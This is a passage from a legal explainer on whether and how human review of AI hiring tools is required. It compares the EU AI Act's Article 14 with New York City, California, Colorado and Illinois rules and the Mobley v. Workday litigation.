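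The Commission must also write guidelines on employers' duties under Article 26. The original Act did not require these guidelines, which might settle what "necessary support" means.

### The standard on human oversight

Providers of hiring tools assess their own compliance, and no outside body checks the tool before it goes on sale. Technical standards are important to this assessment because a tool that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. Harmonised standards are written at the Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal.

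The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. The German standards body's catalogue entry, *AI trustworthiness framework* (DIN, 2026), lists a September 2026 edition for sale. Only a standard on quality management has come out so far, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the European Union cited the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

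CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two European bodies responsible for the standards, have agreed to skip the final vote on AI standards that get a positive result in public consultation. If they do this for the oversight standard, it could be ready sooner, but any changes requested in the consultation would have to wait for the next version.

Even the finished standard is unlikely to specify how many rejected applications a recruiter should read, or how long an employer should allow for each. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market and is not specific to any sector.

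### Does Article 14 require oversight that works?

Reviewers could have the five abilities listed in Article 14 whether they correct a hiring tool well or never correct it. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether the tool would comply in both cases.

Much of the wording supports the narrower reading, under which the possibility of oversight is enough. The system must be one that people "can" oversee, and reviewers must be "enabled" to do the five things. Providers also sell to many employers and cannot control how each one trains its recruiters or assigns their work. The Act requires providers to declare the tool's accuracy but sets no detection rate for the people who review its output. Legislators could have set one if they had wanted to regulate the combined performance of tool and reviewer.

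On the other side, the word "effectively" would add very little if an override button were enough. Under Article 14(2), oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those that remain after other safeguards. A reviewer who catches no errors does not reduce those risks. The oversight measures must also be proportionate to the risks, and the risk of rejecting a job applicant because of their ethnic origin is serious. Supporters of the narrower reading can answer that Article 14(2) sets an aim and does not guarantee a result.

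If a tool passed only when reviewers improved on its performance, a very accurate tool might fail and a mediocre one might pass, because people who take advice from an accurate tool can do worse than the tool alone, as in Peng and colleagues' experiment. Article 14 is about risks to people's rights, so a fairer test would be whether reviewers can find the harmful errors that remain, such as a penalty for career gaps.

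The text best supports a position between the two. Whether people "can effectively" oversee a tool is a factual question that a provider could test by planting wrong scores. If trained recruiters with plenty of time find only 2 of 40, the tool fails Article 14, even if it has an override button. Suppose instead that they find 30 of 40 in the test but only 4 of 40 at work, where they have nine seconds per application. Then the design is probably adequate, and the employer has not given its reviewers the support that Article 26 requires.

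Even under this reading, nobody has set how many errors reviewers must find. If reviewers in a provider's test find 18 of 40 errors, the provider could argue either that oversight works or that it needs a better screen. A checklist of the kind Langer and colleagues describe could confirm that the five abilities exist, which is all the narrower reading requires, but only a performance test can show that reviewers use them successfully. As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the question, and a ruling on a hiring tool is unlikely before Article 14 starts to apply.

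## What United States law says about human review in hiring

No federal law in the United States requires a person to review a hiring tool's output. The rules come from general discrimination law and from a few states and cities, and they differ on whether human review matters. New York City's rules and those in California's privacy regulations don't apply if an employer's decisions involve enough human judgement. Under discrimination law, including newer rules in Illinois and California, an employer can be liable for a discriminatory result even if a person approved every rejection.

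### New York City's test

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law covers software that uses techniques such as machine learning to produce a score, classification or recommendation. According to Inside Privacy, the employer must also use that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The law firm Perkins Coie lists the three uses that meet this test under the city's rules:

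- relying on the output alone
- giving the output more weight than any other criterion
- using the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person

Suppose a recruiter judges applicants on their score, CV and written answers. The law applies if the score counts for 34% and the others for 33% each, but not if the score counts for 33% and the CV for 34%. Recruiters rarely put numbers on their impressions, so an employer can claim that the score mattered no more than anything else, and an outsider has little way to check. Many of the people who followed a biased tool in Wilson and colleagues' experiment might have sincerely made the same claim.

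Another law firm, Fisher Phillips, points out that employers can legitimately conclude that the law does not apply to them if human managers play the predominant role. The firm calls this a loophole and describes proposed state bills that would close it. The bills would also let applicants sue employers and the companies that make and sell the tools.

The loophole is narrower for low-scoring applicants. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city's official FAQ, explains that screening at any point in the hiring process counts as an employment decision. In the example vacancy, the reviewer might weigh many things when choosing among the 200 applicants above the cut-off. But if nobody opens the 650 applications below it, the employer has relied on the score alone to reject those applicants.

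The law does not cover searches for people who haven't applied for the specific job. An employer could therefore use AI to search its database of past applicants without an audit, even if the search consistently overlooks older workers or women.

### What the city requires, and what it checks

An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and must publish a summary. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The audit compares selection or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. It does not test whether human reviewers catch the tool's mistakes, and the law does not require the employer to have reviewers.

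Local Law 144 also doesn't require the employer to act on a bad audit result. If an audit found that a tool selects women at half the rate of men, the employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking that law. The figure could still help an applicant sue under other discrimination laws.

New York City's AI hiring law gives applicants no right to a human review. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to "opt out" by requesting an alternative process or an accommodation. According to the city's FAQ, however, the law requires only that the notice explain how to request a reasonable accommodation under other laws, such as disability law.

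Few employers seem to have published audit reports or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may have broken the law, may not have used a covered tool, or may have decided that their recruiters' judgement meant the law did not apply to them. Nobody can tell which from an employer's website.

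The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached it. Applicants are also unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know exists.

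The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Unlike a published audit, a demonstration could show what a recruiter sees and how they use a score. Employers face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. As of August 2026, the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page showed no change to the three-part test.

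### California's privacy regulations

California requires more of the reviewer. Its privacy regulations apply when a larger for-profit business uses technology to "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making in significant decisions, including hiring. Businesses already using such technology must comply by 1 January 2027.

A business avoids these rules only if a person is genuinely involved. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* and Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA’s New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making* describe the same three conditions:

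| The reviewer must | In hiring |
|---|---|
| Know how to interpret and use the output | Know what a score of 72 measures, and that a blank is not a low score |
| Review and analyse the output and other relevant information | Read the application as well as the score |
| Have authority to make or change the decision | Be able to advance a low scorer without someone else's permission |

This is close to the UK test of meaningful involvement. A manager who glances at a red rating and clicks "reject" would fail the second condition. FTI Consulting's *Navigating Algorithmic Accountability Under CCPA Article 11* warns that an employee who only checks a box doesn't count. In the example vacancy, the regulations would cover the 650 applicants below the cut-off and probably the 140 above it whom the reviewer rejected without reading their applications.

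California considered a much wider rule. A draft from the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) would also have covered tools whose output was "a key factor" in a person's decision. It would have applied to a recruiter who read every application but relied heavily on the scores. The final version excludes that recruiter. *FSOR Appendix B*, the agency's reply to public comments, confirms that the rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions.

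Like the UK test, the three conditions don't require the reviewer to be good at finding the tool's errors. But an employer in California has to review the relevant information, whereas an employer in New York may only have to say that the score wasn't the most important criterion.

Where the regulations apply, the employer must tell applicants about the technology before using it and, on request, explain how it reached the result. FTI Consulting adds that job candidates can opt out entirely, but exceptions in the regulations weaken this right considerably. An employer need not offer an opt-out if it uses the tool only to assess a person's ability to do the job, provided the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Many ranking tools could nominally qualify for this exception.

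An employer can also avoid offering an opt-out by letting applicants appeal to a person. According to Mondaq, that person must know how to interpret the software's output and have authority to change the decision. An applicant whose CV the software misread would probably gain more from an appeal than from opting out.

### California's civil rights regulations

California's Civil Rights Council treats human review differently in a separate set of regulations, which have applied existing employment discrimination law to automated decision systems since 1 October 2025. The regulations include systems that only help a person decide, so they still cover a tool when a recruiter reads every application.

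The regulations do not require human review. They prohibit discrimination, require employers to keep the relevant data for four years, and let either side in a dispute use evidence about anti-bias testing. If an employer never tested its tool, the other side could cite that against it. An employer could also keep records of planted-error tests or blind second reviews to use as evidence, though the regulations do not specify how much weight such evidence should get.

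An employer whose recruiters properly consider every applicant may therefore fall outside California's privacy regulations but still be liable under the state's civil rights regulations if the tool leads the recruiters to reject too many older applicants.

### What is left of Colorado's AI law

Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in 2024, but it never took effect in its original form. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the new law will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

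SB 26-189, which replaces Colorado's 2024 AI law, drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) adds that employers no longer have to do impact assessments. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes what remains as focused on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review.

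The new law applies when a tool "materially influences" an important decision. National Law Review explains that this means playing a meaningful role in the decision, which is a lower threshold than New York's. A score that determines which applications a recruiter reads first could well meet it, even if the recruiter makes the final choice and gives more weight to the CV.

According to the privacy group EPIC, after an adverse decision people can correct inaccurate personal information and, in some cases, have a person review and reconsider the result. Like other reviews on request, this would help the nurse whose registration the software missed more than it would help someone rejected because of a badly chosen criterion.

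EPIC also points out that the law exempts many industries and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. An applicant whose employer ignores a request for review can't sue under this law. The attorney general has to write detailed rules before the law takes effect, and those rules could greatly affect how often applicants get a review.

### Illinois requires notice and non-discrimination

Illinois has no general requirement for human review of hiring tools. An amendment to its Human Rights Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI in recruitment or hiring in a way that has a discriminatory effect. It also bans using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected characteristics such as race, and requires employers to give notice that they use AI for these purposes. The notice provision refers to "an employee", so there is some doubt about whether it covers job applicants,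 unless the state's rules settle the question.

The amendment has no exemption for employers whose recruiters make the final decision. If a tool leads recruiters to reject Black applicants at a higher rate, the law still applies to the employer even though the recruiters approved each rejection.

An older Illinois law requires employers that use AI to analyse recorded video interviews to tell applicants, explain how the AI works and get their consent. Employers that rely solely on that analysis to choose whom to invite for an in-person interview must also collect and report data on applicants' race and ethnicity. The law does not define how much human review ends sole reliance, so a quick glance at each video might be enough to avoid the reporting.

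### The claim against Workday

The most important American case on AI hiring tools, *Mobley v. Workday*, is against a software supplier rather than an employer. Derek Mobley has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 with companies that use Workday's software, and says that every one rejected him. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. Other applicants over 40 have joined his age claim.

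US discrimination law covers employers and, in many cases, their agents. Mobley argues that Workday is an agent because employers have delegated to it part of their traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants. The law firm Akin reports that the court found this plausible in 2024, largely because of how much automation and decision-making authority the software allegedly had.

The court distinguished this from software that only carries out an employer's instructions. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) explains that if the employer alone chose the criteria, Workday would be no more responsible than the maker of a spreadsheet that sorted applicants by age. A knock-out question about the right to work would only carry out the employer's instructions, but a model that determines on its own how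 well someone's skills match a job would probably do more than that.

The applicants' evidence that nobody reviewed their applications is mostly indirect:

| What the applicants point to | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|
| "Automated" rejection emails for jobs they were qualified for | A recruiter may have rejected them, and the software then sent a standard email |
| Rejections that sometimes came within minutes | A knock-out question written by the employer may have rejected them |
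| Workday's website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning" candidates | Employers may not have used the feature for these jobs |

Top Class Actions (2025) reports the allegation that rejections came within minutes. In one instance, Mobley received a rejection at 1.50am, less than an hour after applying. It is very unlikely that a recruiter read that application, but the timing alone can't show whether an AI score or a fixed rule rejected it. The employer's logs could show which it was if they record what triggered the rejection.

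### What the court has decided so far

No court has found that Workday's software discriminates. The rulings have concerned which claims can go ahead, and who can bring them together:

| Date | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Workday could plausibly be an agent of the employers |
| 16 May 2025 | Applicants aged 40 and over could receive notice of the age claim and join it |
| 6 March 2026 | The federal age discrimination law protects applicants as well as employees; some other claims needed amending |
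| 22 June 2026 | Claims under California law could go ahead |

The March ruling attracted a lot of attention, but the employment lawyer Bussing summed up its effect as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. HR Dive reports that the judge dismissed certain California claims and one person's disability claim, and gave the applicants until 27 March to fix the problems. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June the judge let the California claims proceed, ruling that Workday's headquarters in the state gave them a solid enough basis.

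The May 2025 ruling covers human review in the most detail. Workday argued that its software did not recommend anyone, and appeared to rely on the idea that it could not reject people unless the employer took some part. The judge replied that software can take part in a decision without automatically rejecting anyone. An applicant could qualify for the group if the software rated them a "low" match and passed that rating to the employer, even if a person then made the decision.

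That was a preliminary ruling, which required only plausible allegations. Workday is now challenging the group at a stage where the court examines the evidence more closely. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings from 10 November. In one, Workday asks the judge to split up the age claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined. In the other, it opposes a wider class action that it says could include millions of applicants.

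Workday's main argument is that recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject, and that the court would therefore have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the case, and that the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data didn't include it.

According to Workday, applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because most applicants for most jobs get a rejection or silence. A more useful comparison would be whether the gap in rejection rates between older and younger applicants was larger when the feature was on. Neither side can easily make that comparison if the data contain no ages.

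The judge is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins on the age claim, the applicants who joined would have to pursue it individually, which few could afford.

### Why a reviewer is not a defence

Mobley's age claim is based on disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms a protected group more than others even if nobody intended it to. Under the test in the May 2025 order, applicants must identify a practice and show that it caused a significant disparity. They don't have to show that the software made the final decision.

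A fair-minded reviewer may not protect an employer from a discrimination claim over a biased tool, because the Supreme Court rejected a similar defense in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut used a written test to decide who could be considered for promotion. About 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with 80% of white candidates, a selection-rate ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Court held that this result did not defeat a claim by Black employees who had failed the test, because each of them had lost the chance to compete.

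The same could happen with a ranking tool. In the earlier example, equal numbers of women and men applied, and the tool's selection-rate ratio was 0.67. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign of a problem. If the reviewer then invites ten women and ten men to interview, the interview rates are equal, but the reviewer never saw the women below the cut-off.

*Teal* applies less clearly if the reviewer reads every application and can advance anyone, since the score then doesn't stop anyone from competing. The employer could argue that its reviewers would have chosen the same people without the tool. Judgements the reviewers recorded before seeing the scores would again be useful evidence.

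Human judgement can also be discriminatory. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court held that employees could bring disparate-impact claims against supervisors' subjective decisions. An employer that replaces its tool's rankings with recruiters' intuition could therefore still face a disparate-impact claim over the recruiters' decisions.

If applicants prove a disparity, an employer can still defend the practice. In race and sex claims, it must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Applicants can respond that a less discriminatory alternative would have served the employer equally well. Reading applications just below the cut-off might be such an alternative, if the employer had refused to try it. Age claims are easier to defend against, because the employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

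Human review can also help a defendant by making it harder for applicants to sue together. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women bring one class action over pay and promotion, largely because local managers had made the decisions at their own discretion. Workday's November argument is similar. A reviewer who changes almost nothing could therefore help a company in court by making each rejection look like a separate decision.

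A Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 explicitly bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

### What federal policy has changed

The federal government has largely withdrawn from this kind of case. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, to stop using disparate impact in enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC also deleted its guidance on checking AI selection tools for adverse impact. The agency had cited that guidance when it supported Mobley earlier in the case.

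The order did not change the statutes or the Supreme Court's decisions, so applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves. But they have lost the help of the EEOC, which can investigate an employer and demand its records before anyone sues, while a rejected applicant usually can't find out that a tool scored them. An employer that relies on the policy change also takes a risk, because a later administration could reverse it.

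The administration also challenged state AI laws in a December 2025 executive order, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over them and criticised Colorado's law by name. Lowenstein Sandler lists both the order and the lawsuit against Colorado's original law among the complications employers faced there. An executive order can't override a state law by itself. That takes a court ruling or an act of Congress, and as of December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed an act that overrides the state and city rules on hiring tools.

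### The laws side by side

| Law | What triggers it | What the reviewer must do | What applicants get |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | The score is the only criterion, the weightiest one, or overrules another conclusion | Nothing | Notice and a published bias audit |
| California privacy regulations, compliance by 1 January 2027 | A tool decides without human involvement | To avoid the rules: understand the output, analyse it with other information, and have authority to change the decision | Notice, an explanation, and an opt-out with wide exceptions |
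| California civil rights regulations | A tool makes an employment decision or helps a person make it | Nothing | Protection from discrimination |
| Colorado, SB 26-189, from 1 January 2027 unless delayed | A tool materially influences the decision | Reconsider some adverse decisions on request | Notice, correction of personal data, and human review in some cases |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | An employer uses AI in recruitment or hiring | Nothing | Notice, with some doubt about applicants, and protection from discrimination |
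| Federal disparate-impact law | A practice causes a significant disparity | Nothing | The right to sue |
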